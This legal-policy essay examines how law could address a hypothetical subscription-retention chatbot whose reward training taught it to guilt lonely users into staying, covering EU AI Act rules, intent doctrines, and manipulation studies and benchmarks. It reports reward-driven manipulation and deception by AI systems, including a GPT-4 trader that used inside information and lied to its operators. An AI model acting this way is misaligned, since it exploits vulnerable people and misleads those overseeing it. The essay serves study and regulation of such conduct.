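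National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, will handle most cases. Anyone can complain to them, including the daughter who wrote to the retention assistant's maker. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), researchers note that this mostly decentralised system could lead to uneven enforcement. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union reduced that risk somewhat in the 2026 amendments by giving the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. The AI Office would therefore probably handle a case like the flattering version of GPT-4o. A retailer that built a retention assistant on another company's model would still answer to a national authority.

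### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this.

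The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of human control, and cyberattacks. It describes the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must evaluate their models, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and add safeguards if a model exceeds it.

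That assessment does not depend on anyone's intent. A developer has to examine a model's capabilities and tendencies, including any tendency to manipulate or deceive, before anyone is hurt. This suits learned manipulation much better than a rule that depends on finding a victim.

But the code is about manipulation on the scale of elections, and a chatbot that holds on to a few thousand subscribers would hardly count. The code also applies to the developer of the original model. A company that trains that model further on its retention figures normally uses far too little computing power to take on the developer's duties, so perhaps nobody has to repeat the assessment after the training that taught the model to manipulate. The code could still help indirectly, because if developers publish good tests for manipulation, other companies will find it harder to claim that they couldn't check their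 chatbots.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The retention assistant under Article 5

On the Commission's reading, the retention assistant uses prohibited techniques. The question about the subscriber's evenings is manipulative because training selected it for its effect on lonely people, and "I will miss you" is probably deceptive. The company must tell her that she is talking to an AI, which makes that sentence less misleading, but the Commission accepts in its guidelines that people can be deceived despite such a notice. Recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices such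 as advertising, and the company might argue that both messages are ordinary marketing. But the Commission expects lawful persuasion to be open about the system's objectives, and the assistant conceals why it is asking.

More lonely subscribers stayed subscribed after hearing the line than after an ordinary reply, which is good evidence of distortion. An authority could look at the lonely subscribers separately instead of averaging their reactions with everyone else's.

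The case would probably fail for lack of significant harm. A subscriber who stays for four more months at $15 a month loses $60, and even a thousand such losses may not significantly harm any individual. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting vulnerabilities, would not help because it covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under the guidelines, loneliness isn't one of these vulnerabilities, although exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

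The same training could produce a much more serious case in another business. Suppose a betting site uses the assistant, and a man who has lost most of his savings asks it to close his account. The assistant has learned that such customers tend to stay if it reminds them how close they came to winning. It reminds him, and he stays and loses the rest. The harm is clearly significant, and the company could have foreseen it. If a court accepted the Commission's reading of "purposefully", the ban would apply even though nobody at the company had thought of the tactic. If the court required a human purpose, the ban would not apply until someone at the company learned of the tactic and chose to keep it.

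The harm from a $15 subscription is probably too small for the company to breach Article 5(1)(a), even if the manager read the daughter's letter, looked at the retention figures and kept the tactic because it exploits loneliness. The regulator would have to go back to consumer law, which sets no minimum level of harm.

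## Can the missing intent be found in the company or in the system?

Consumer law would let a regulator stop the retention assistant without proving what anybody at the company knew or wanted. But the FTC must prove at least implied knowledge to collect a civil penalty, the SEC must usually prove scienter, and a court may decide that the EU's ban on manipulation applies only if a human meant to manipulate. A company whose software learned its tactics by itself will say that nobody had the required state of mind. Before accepting this, a court can look for it in the people who built and ran the system, in the company as a whole, and in the software.

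### What the engineer knew

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with a program designed by its owner, Mr Boonen. If the program found too few prices on the exchange, it offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data, and other traders' orders ran out. Quoine's own software then bought ether for two customers at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had known this, which could have made the contracts invalid. But the programs had traded with each other around midnight, and no human had known about the trades when they happened.

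In *Quoine v. B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produces the same output), so it could do only what Boonen had programmed. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be acting by mistake, and whether he had set out to exploit this. It found that he had not, so the trades stood. Boonen knew that somebody's error was one possible reason for a trade at that price, but his main aim was to protect his firm if something unexpected happened.

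Parts of this reasoning would help someone suing over the retention assistant. The court expected programmers to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. By analogy, it would be enough that the engineer knew the score would reward playing on customers' weaknesses, even if she did not foresee the sentence "I will miss you." The court also treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

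But the finding about Boonen would help the engineer. If she has read about the experiments by Williams and colleagues, she knows that training a chatbot on a retention score may teach it to manipulate people, just as Boonen knew that an error might trigger his fallback price. She may still sincerely expect the assistant to succeed by offering cheaper plans. In that case she is at most reckless, and only if the risk she ignored was serious.

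It is also doubtful whether a court would use the same test for a system that learns. The Singapore court examined the programmer's knowledge because his choices determined the program's output, whereas nobody chose the assistant's replies. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for an AI that could "be said to have a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* warns that the programmer's knowledge may be the wrong thing to examine in such cases, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the same problem for contracts that these systems make on their own.

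Unlike a programmer who writes a program once, an engineer who retrains an assistant every month makes a new decision each time, with another month of retention figures and complaints to look at. The Singapore court held that knowledge gained after the programming also counts if someone learns of the problem and lets the program keep running to profit from it.

Lord Mance, a retired British Supreme Court judge, dissented because he thought the majority's test came close to requiring prophecy. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he pointed out that Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Under a similar test, the maker of the retention assistant would be treated as knowing whatever a person watching the conversation would have realised. That is a fair basis for undoing a transaction,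 which was all Lord Mance proposed, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. Imposing a penalty on the same basis would be harsh, because it would punish the company for knowledge that nobody had.

### What the manager knew

The High Court of Australia's 2024 decision in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* shows that a manager can be liable without knowing very much. Captain Cook College sold online courses, which students paid for with government loans. Students still enrolled on a set date owed the debt, and the recruiters who had signed them up earned a commission. Until September 2015, the college phoned new students to check that they understood the cost, and it withdrew those it couldn't reach. Then it stopped withdrawing them and let students make the call with the recruiter beside them. Its revenue rose from about A$326,000 in August to A$18.9 million in December. About 6,000 students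 enrolled under the new process and were still enrolled on the set date, and 86.5% of them never logged in to the course.

Wills, an executive at the college's parent company, oversaw the change. A lower court thought he was not knowingly involved at first, because he had not fully appreciated how important the old safeguards were. The High Court held that this test required him to know too much. Wills knew that recruiters might mislead students, that the change would remove protection against this, and that it would probably bring in more students and money. He did not have to know how many people would end up with useless debts.

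The manager who reads the daughter's letter and keeps the tactic is in a similar position, and does not need to know how many subscribers have received the message or its exact wording. A manager who has seen only a rise in retention knows far less than Wills did. Wills had discussed an investigation of a partner campus without the safeguards, where about 85% of the students who passed the date had never logged in, whereas a rise in retention is just what everyone at the company hoped for. The manager's position would be different if staff had once reviewed the assistant's conversations and the manager had stopped the reviews because the company was losing subscribers because of them.

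### Adding up what employees knew

Often no single person knows enough. The engineer may know that the score can reward manipulation, an analyst may know that retention has risen most among people who live alone, and someone in customer support may know that the chatbot made a subscriber feel guilty about leaving.

Courts usually look for one person whose state of mind counts as the company's. Under an Australian statute described in Chambers' *Can related bodies corporate sleep easy*, what directors, employees and agents do within their authority counts as the company's own conduct. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, notes in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025) that Australian statutes of this type let a court combine, to some extent, one person's conduct with another's fault. But a single person must still have had the whole state of mind that the law requires.

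American courts disagree about whether a company can be treated as knowing the sum of what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. A federal appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court set aside a verdict under the False Claims Act because the jury could have found a guilty state of mind by combining what several innocent employees knew.

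Courts in securities cases tend to look for at least one official with scienter. But in 2008 the Seventh Circuit suggested that some falsehoods are so glaring that someone senior must have known. Its hypothetical example was General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Senior officials could much more easily miss a retention assistant that manipulates 2% of the people who try to cancel.

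There is a good argument for adding up what different employees know, because otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its engineers from talking to customer support. Three facts can together imply a fourth, so a company that has the three arguably knows the fourth. But adding up can't produce an intent that nobody at the company had, such as an intent to exploit lonely people. It might therefore support a civil penalty, for which knowledge is enough, but not a charge that requires purpose.

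### Reading intent from a company's systems

Bant's own theory, systems intentionality, does not require finding a guilty individual. A company pursues its aims through systems such as standard procedures, bonus schemes and software. According to Bant, these systems both reveal the company's state of mind and embody it. She compares the company to a cook following a recipe. If we watch someone follow every step of a pancake recipe, we can tell that they mean to make pancakes, whether they beat the eggs by hand or with a machine, and whatever their helper was thinking. A cook who claims to have been making a cake has to show that something went wrong, which gets harder if pancakes come out every day and the cook never changes the recipe.

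Two judges of the High Court of Australia used this reasoning against the college, which had argued that it never intended recruiters to mislead anybody. Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems", and that a court can infer what a company intends from how it designs them. She thought the relevant evidence included the "default settings on automated programs" and patterns of harm to a particular class of customer.

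Justice Edelman agreed that a company can have an intention that no individual in it has. He added that people intend the means they choose as well as their ends. Someone who flies to Manchester to escape pursuers intends to go there, even if it is the last place they want to be. The college wanted profit, and its chosen means was keeping students who should never have enrolled. The regulator did not have to name anyone who had decided to do this.

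It is unclear how far the decision goes. Bant thinks two more judges arguably endorsed Justice Gordon's analysis, but accepts that the court endorsed her theory only in part. The court was applying a ban on unconscionable conduct that expressly covers a "system of conduct or pattern of behaviour". The college's managers also knew a great deal about the risks, since its registers recorded more than 200 complaints between 2014 and 2016. It would be harder to apply the decision to a company that had no warning.

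On Bant's theory, the retention assistant's maker would have trouble claiming that its system had made a mistake. A mistake occurs when some step fails to work properly, as when the cook's food processor breaks down, but the assistant's training worked as the engineer had set it up to work. Bant treats software as one of the tools through which a company acts, not as an agent with intentions. A court applying her theory would consider the assistant together with the 30-day score, the release of each new version and the company's failure to read any conversations, which all form a system for finding whatever keeps people paying.

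It is harder to say that the company chose to exploit loneliness. For Justice Edelman, intention requires a choice of ends or means, and foreseeing a consequence is only evidence of that choice. The college removed two safeguards because they limited its revenue, but the assistant's maker never had any to remove. Justice Edelman also described the theory as applying to systems built with the authority of senior people, and the executives here approved the assistant and perhaps the score, but not the tactic. Bant worries that limiting the theory this way would let executives plead ignorance of practices that their company had tolerated for years.

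The company's profit may not depend much on the tactic either. Suppose 500,000 people try to cancel in a year and 10,000 of them are lonely. The assistant's emotional appeals keep an extra 1,000 of the lonely customers, while its offers of cheaper plans keep an extra 24,500 of the others. The appeals then account for about 4% of the gain, and the company would hardly notice if they stopped. But a betting site might get most of its gain from a few customers who can't stop gambling, and a court could more fairly conclude that its system works by exploiting them. Justice Gordon similarly wrote that a company running a predatory business model implicitly knows that it needs vulnerable customers.

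The retention assistant's maker chose a method that adopts any tactic that works, much as an employer might tell a salesman to close the deal and not to say how he did it. That choice deserves blame, and it closely resembles the indifference that Klenk considers the mark of a manipulator. Recklessness describes it better than intent does, provided that the company was aware of a serious risk. If the choice counted as intent, every company would intend whatever its software learned, and intent would hardly differ from negligence. A system is the clearest evidence of intent when someone asked for the feature, as Coscia did when he commissioned his decoy orders.

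### Could the assistant itself intend to manipulate?

In a 2018 patent case that SCL quotes, the UK Supreme Court remarked that courts already know how to identify a company's governing mind and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intent that could help and don't require deciding whether software is conscious.

Carroll and colleagues want a definition of intent that distinguishes systems that manipulate by chance from those that do so reliably in pursuit of an objective. One of them, Hal Ashton, had already proposed definitions modelled on criminal law. In the most basic one, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The table applies these conditions to the assistant, with "I will miss you" as the action and the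 subscriber's decision to stay as the result.

| Ashton's condition | Does the assistant meet it? | What a court would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| It had alternatives | Yes, it could have written many other replies | The version of the model that spoke to her |
| It can observe the result | Partly; it sees her say that she will stay, but not whether she is still paying on day 30 | A description of what data the model and the training process receive |
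| It foresees that the action causes the result | Unclear | Experiments on the model, or a way to interpret its internal workings |
| It benefits from the result | Yes, if raising the score counts as a benefit | The reward and the training records |

The answers depend partly on what counts as the system. The model writes the replies to subscribers, but only the training process receives data on whether they paid. If a court considers the two together, only foresight remains in doubt. Training can make a reply more common without teaching the model to predict the reply's effect, so the assistant's success with the line doesn't prove that it foresaw anything.

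Meeting all four conditions would show only that the assistant intended the subscriber to stay, which an honest retention chatbot also intends. To show that it intended to manipulate her, a court would have to apply the conditions to a different result, such as making her feel too guilty to think clearly about leaving.

Causal definitions are better at separating an end from the means to it. As Carroll and colleagues roughly summarize it, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended if the system performed it, could have done something else, and expected no other action to serve its goals better. Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors built on this work in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Under their definition, roughly, a system acts to bring about an outcome if, had that outcome been guaranteed anyway, some other action would have been just as good for the system.

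An engineer could test this idea by retraining the assistant from the start in a simulation where subscribers stay whatever it says. If the line about missing them never became common, that would suggest it originally became common because it kept people subscribed. She could then run a simulation in which lonely subscribers feel equally guilty after every reply. If the line again failed to become common, it had probably kept people subscribed by making them feel guilty. These experiments would show why training selected the line, which is what Pepp and co-authors' definition of manipulation depends on, but they wouldn't show that the finished model plans anything.

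To test for planning, the engineer could leave the model unchanged but tell it something different about the situation, for instance that the subscriber has already paid for another year. If the model then dropped the emotional appeal, it would be adapting its behaviour to its goal, which Carroll and colleagues suggest could be a useful sign of intent. If it kept making the appeal, the behaviour would look more like a habit.

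A subscriber's own copy of the conversation would not be enough for any of these tests. The experiment with the paid-up subscriber requires querying the same version of the model many times, and the retraining requires the company's code, data and original model. The formal definitions also refer to the system's goals and its model of the world, and Carroll and colleagues point out that in language models this world model is often implicit and hard to get at. They regard tools for examining a model's internal workings as promising, but a regulator would need the company's cooperation or an order to use them.

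### Whose intent would it be?

Suppose a court applies the tests and finds that the assistant intended to exploit the subscriber's loneliness. That finding alone makes nobody liable. The laws on fraud and manipulation apply to people and companies, and the program has no money to pay a fine. An employer is generally liable for a fraud that an employee commits in the course of the job, but only because the law has a rule to that effect. A court would need a similar rule for software. The Australian statute on corporate conduct refers to directors, employees and agents, and Bant doesn't think that algorithmic tools can sensibly count as agents.

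Manabat's *Artificial Insider* discusses an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, used inside information and then lied to its operators about it. The same lie from a human trader would be strong evidence of scienter. But Manabat found no statute or SEC rule on insider trading by AI, so under Rule 10b-5 the SEC would still have to find scienter in a person or a firm.

Making the assistant a legal person would not solve this. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has treated companies, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question, prosecute and replace. If the assistant became a legal person without such officeholders, the subscriber could sue it but would probably collect nothing, and the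 court would have nobody to question.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would attribute the conduct without giving the software any legal status. The paper proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine, and applies this approach to wrongful death claims against a chatbot provider. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the conduct could then count as that of a developer, deployer or user.

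This would suit private claims for compensation, where judges have often developed the rules of attribution themselves. It is less suitable for crimes and heavy penalties, because a company that had tested its chatbot carefully could be punished for an intention that nobody there had or could have discovered.

### Judging the makers without looking for intent

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should stop looking for intentions in software. They say current AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do, so a law that depends on intention might give companies immunity for what their software does. They compare AI programs to agents who act for somebody else and create risks without intending anything. They hold the people who design, deploy and use the programs responsible, and think the law should judge these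 people by objective standards. It can presume that they intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable.

Ayres and Balkin also think that nobody should be able to lower their legal duties by replacing a human with a program. Suppose an employee on the company's cancellation line learned by trial and error that lonely customers stay if he says he will miss them. It would be odd if the company owed its customers less because a chatbot did the same thing to 10,000 of them. But the employee knows what he is doing. Where the law requires a state of mind, the company may be liable only because the employee's state of mind counts as its own. When a chatbot replaces him, nobody has that knowledge, and Ayres and Balkin would instead judge the company by what it could have foreseen.

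The outcome then depends on how specifically the company had to foresee the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law and personal injuries, predicts that AI developers will argue they could not foresee a harm because it arose in a novel or obscure way. It rejects this argument for putting responsibility in the wrong place. That position also makes sense for the retention assistant, since its maker could have foreseen the kind of tactic it used, even if not the exact sentence.

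Ayres and Balkin's theory fits consumer law well, because that law already relies mainly on objective tests. It is of little use where the law makes a state of mind part of the violation, as Section 10(b) does after *Hochfelder*. Presuming that a trader intended the foreseeable effects of his trades would also be hard to reconcile with *Phillips*, where even knowledge of those effects wasn't enough. Only a legislature could change the test in these cases.

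### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's legislature has made a narrower change. Its statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

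AB 316 takes away a defence, but the plaintiff still has to prove her case. Suppose the subscriber sues the company for fraud over "I will miss you". She has to prove, among other things, that the company knew the sentence was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that it meant her to rely on it. If the company answers that nobody there had ever seen the sentence, it is denying part of her claim, and AB 316 does not relieve her of proving that part. The statute is more useful in a negligence case, because the company can't argue that the chatbot's own choice, rather than careless training, caused the loss. Even then, courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

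A company that says "nobody knew, because the system learned this by itself" is both denying knowledge and pointing to the AI's autonomy, so its argument will be hard to classify. A court would probably allow the argument as evidence of what the company knew or could have foreseen, but not as a reason to blame the software instead. AB 316 doesn't help prosecutors, because it covers only civil claims for harm to a plaintiff. It doesn't help the SEC either, because a state can't change what federal securities law requires the agency to prove.

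## How can manipulation be proved from its effects?

A regulator who doesn't have to prove intent usually still has to prove that a practice distorted people's decisions or was likely to. Some rules and remedies also require causation (a customer did something because of the practice) and harm (she was worse off as a result). All three depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the practice. For example, we need some idea of what a subscriber would have done on a plain cancellation page to show that the retention assistant kept her, and some idea of how she would have fared if she had left to show that it harmed her.

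The baseline is the situation used for comparison. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The simplest baseline is the person as she was before she encountered the system, but Carroll and colleagues point out that people change anyway, often for the better. For example, a subscriber might decide to stay because a new series has started. The right baseline is what she would have done without the assistant. Nobody can observe this for any one person, but it can be estimated for a large group.

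### Who stayed because of the assistant?

In this invented example, 10,000 subscribers ask to cancel in one month, and the company randomly assigns them to two groups of 5,000. One group gets a plain cancellation process, and 900 people (18%) stay. The other gets the retention assistant, and 1,350 (27%) stay. Because assignment was random, about 900 people in the second group would probably have stayed with the plain process too, so the assistant kept about 450 extra people. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate is about 370 to 530, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

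This is strong evidence about the group, but no subscriber can tell from it whether she was one of the 450. If the assistant drove nobody away, then 900 of the 1,350 people who stayed would have stayed anyway and the assistant kept the other 450, so each of the 1,350 has a one-in-three chance of being someone it kept. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, a subscriber would have to show that the assistant more likely than not caused her to stay. On these figures alone, all 1,350 would lose, although the assistant almost certainly kept hundreds of them. The figures would be enough by themselves only if the assistant had more than doubled the share who stayed, to over 36%.

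The assumption that the assistant drove nobody away helps the company here. If its pleading drove away 300 people who would otherwise have stayed, it must have kept 750 who would otherwise have left to finish with 1,350. That is more than half of those who stayed. A subscriber's lawyer therefore has a reason to look for customers the assistant drove away. Their number can't be worked out from the totals, because each customer driven away cancels out one the assistant kept.

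Figures about people like her might make a stronger case. Suppose 100 people in each group had mentioned living alone, and 15 stayed after the plain process and 45 after talking to the assistant. The assistant then probably caused 30 of those 45 to stay, or two in three. But a lawyer who tries twenty different subgroups should expect about one to show a statistically significant effect by chance, so the lawyer needs a good reason for choosing this one. The subscriber's own conversation may also provide evidence about her in particular, for example if she wrote that she had already joined a competitor and then changed her mind just after the assistant mentioned her evenings.

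A regulator can often avoid this problem, because consumer law in both the United States and the EU covers practices that are likely to mislead or distort, and a result for the group is good evidence of that. The same result can be used to estimate the money involved. If the 450 extra people each paid $15 a month for four more months, the company received $27,000 from people who would otherwise have left. Nobody can say which 450 they were, but $20 for each of the 1,350 would add up to the same sum. The true loss may be smaller, since somebody who got $5 worth of films a month from a $15 subscription lost only $10 a month.

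### An honest discount could do the same

Suppose that another 5,000 people get a truthful offer of a cheaper plan, and 1,350 of them stay. The discount has also kept about 450 people, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. So proving that the assistant changed people's decisions doesn't prove that it manipulated them. A regulator also needs evidence of how the assistant changed those decisions.

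False statements are the easiest evidence to find, because somebody can compare what the assistant wrote with the facts. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had a scripted buyer ask each AI seller five factual questions, and a program checked the answers against a record of the product and its known defects. A regulator's staff could pose as customers and do much the same. But a question about what the subscriber will do with her evenings contains no factual claim to check.

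Concealment matters for tactics like that one. If the assistant tells people that it is there to help them decide, while its score counts only payments, it has concealed something they would probably want to know. It is harder to establish what customers understood, and asking them is unreliable. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be mistaken about how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. People can also miss a system's influence. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of participants in a study followed the advice of Anthropic's model Claude, but only a small fraction acknowledged its role in their decision. So if most subscribers said in a survey that the chatbot had not influenced them, that would be weak evidence for the company.

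A better test would be to remove the concealment. The company could tell a random half of the people who mention living alone that the chatbot is rewarded for keeping them, and that it will bring up their evenings because this tends to work. If the share who stay fell from 45% to nearly 15%, the tactic probably depended on people not understanding it. An honest discount should still work after an equally blunt explanation. The company would need to test that too, since some people might leave just because they found the warning unpleasant. But a tactic that still works after disclosure may still be manipulative, as when the guilt trip by Janice's father worked even though she could see exactly what he was doing.

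Later behaviour can reveal regret. Suppose that 720 of the 900 people who stayed after the plain process used the service the following month, compared with 765 of the 1,350 who stayed after talking to the assistant. If the assistant didn't change the habits of people who would have stayed anyway, only 45 of its 450 extra subscribers used the service, and the other nine in ten paid for something they didn't use. The company would find this hard to explain if most of the people who stayed because of the discount kept watching films.

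Complaints are a worse guide, because a regulator who waited for them might miss the most effective tactic. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine that a companion app had replied to their goodbye in one of six ways. Replies that were needy or described grabbing the user made people much more inclined to give up the app and to criticise it to others. The reply that promised "one more thing" had neither effect compared with a neutral goodbye, although it had kept people talking longest in the earlier experiment. When asked, people did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

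Conversations can also show whether the assistant targeted vulnerable people, for instance if it asked about evenings mostly when somebody had mentioned living alone. The company would say, correctly, that every good salesperson adapts to the customer, and that offering a cheaper plan to people who complain about the price is targeting too. But a cheaper plan responds to their reason for leaving, whereas loneliness isn't why the subscriber wants to cancel and only makes her easier to keep.

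None of this shows how many people a particular tactic kept. To estimate that number, the company could give another 5,000 people the same assistant with its appeals to loneliness blocked. If 1,250 of them stayed, the appeals would account for about 100 of the 450 extra subscribers, and cheaper plans and everything else would account for the other 350 or so. But the range of uncertainty around that 100 would be about 15 to 185. Even a company with thousands of cancellations a month may struggle to measure the effect of a tactic that reaches few of its customers.

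### Experiments with real people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure both how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how the model affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view on a public policy, a choice of investments or a choice of health supplements. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of shifting their views in one direction. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, and gave another only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. The remaining participants read cards with one-sided arguments, as a baseline.

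The table covers people who started out neutral or already leaned the way the model or cards were pushing. It gives the share who moved at least half the remaining distance in that direction.

| Topic | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Investments | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health supplements | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Differences between the cards explain much of why the model looks very influential on investments but no better than a few cards on health. The health cards carried reviews supposedly written by members of a focus group, and they moved far more people than the investment cards, which gave analysts' arguments. Compared with weaker cards, the same conversations about health might have looked alarming. A company accused of manipulation could exploit this by comparing its chatbot with a cancellation process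 that was already obstructive. If 27% of people had stayed after going through six pages of warnings, the retention assistant would seem to have no effect.

An AI judge checked the model's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal. Yet the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position. These appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them when somebody was already resisting. Either way, a regulator who finds guilt trips in a company's transcripts has not yet shown that they stopped anyone from leaving.

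Conversely, the measured effects include honest persuasion, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They suggest that a conversation may simply have helped people engage with the details of the investments. The experiments also cannot show the significant harm that the EU AI Act's ban requires, because inflicting such harm on volunteers would be unethical. The researchers did not examine highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, which are what the retention assistant learned.

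People find it hard to agree on what counts as a manipulative reply. The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set made up largely of borderline ones. Experts who labelled a few of these agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance would predict, and with ordinary raters no more often than chance. If lawyers count the manipulative messages in a company's logs, the other side's expert will probably reach a different total.

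*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises two years of work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with over 80,000 participants. The institute found that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. This makes it more believable that a chatbot could keep many extra subscribers, but a chatbot can persuade people without manipulating them.

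For a court, the experiment on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues may be a better model. Only the chatbot's reply to the goodbye varied, so the researchers could conclude that it caused the extra messages. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the promise of "one more thing" worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. A company would therefore have trouble arguing that its chatbot's conversations are too short to affect customers. But the participants gave up a minute or two, which doesn't show that the same line would make somebody pay for another month.

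### What benchmarks can and can't prove

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers also use benchmarks, fixed sets of tests that they can run on many models. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gave 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies. It tested for six kinds of dark pattern, including flattery, bias towards the developer's own products and attempts to make friends with the user. On average, the judges found the pattern that a prompt was meant to elicit in 48% of conversations. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all now old models.

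Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so the 48% does not measure how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary conversations. Some of the categories are also doubtful. Prompts in the user retention category ask for friendship and support. One comes from somebody who has had a terrible day and "could really use a friend right now", and a kind reply could easily count as a dark pattern. Another category covers harmful content, such as an essay recommending starvation diets, which may be dangerous without manipulating the person who requested it.

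The AI judges were also more reliable for some categories than others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with human raters was at least 0.90 for harmful content but only 0.42 to 0.56 for "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it. The Gemini judge was more lenient than the others about Gemini models' bias towards their own brand. Since no real users took part, the benchmark provides no evidence that any reply changed what somebody did.

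*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in longer conversations across 1,000 scenarios. The more manipulative a model's replies were, the less the user resisted, with a correlation of about −0.89. But GPT-4o played the user and a version of GPT-4o also judged the conversations, so the correlation may reflect how GPT-4o represents manipulation more than how people respond to it. Simulated users can also change a model's behaviour. In the Google DeepMind research, the model given only a goal used manipulative techniques in 22.3% of its replies to simulated users and in 8.8% of its replies to real people.

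Results from Zaman and colleagues suggest that a company would have a poor defence of its chatbot if it cited the underlying model's good score on a benchmark. They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios that included bargaining, debating and selling, and ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each task. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, close to zero, and the model that manipulated most in debates did so least in sales. Six models are too few to measure any single correlation well, but the results give no sign that good behaviour in one task carries over to another. A bad score would be equally weak evidence against the company. In either case, the company may have changed the model since the test by training it on retention.

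Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that most evaluations examine a model by itself and neglect its interaction with people. Benchmarks are still useful for deciding which systems to investigate, but to prove a case, a regulator would need evidence about the system that customers actually used.

### Who has the records?

Most of that evidence is in the company's own files. The table lists the records that would matter most for the retention assistant.

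| Record | What a regulator could learn from it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward specification | The company rewarded payment on day 30 and nothing else | Which tactics the assistant learned |
| Test logs | How many people stayed with each version, and whether chance decided who got it | Why they stayed |
| Conversation samples | What the assistant said, and to whom | Whether it changed anybody's decision |
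| Comparisons of model versions | When a tactic appeared, and whether retention rose with it | Whether something else changed at the same time |

These records are most useful together. If the company can match each conversation to the version of the model that produced it and to the customer's later payments, an investigator can check whether people who mentioned living alone began to stay subscribed more often once the question about evenings appeared. She should ask for all the conversations in which people mention loneliness, bereavement or illness, not just a random sample. She also needs the old versions of the model, because if the company overwrites the assistant every month, nobody can rerun the version the subscriber used.

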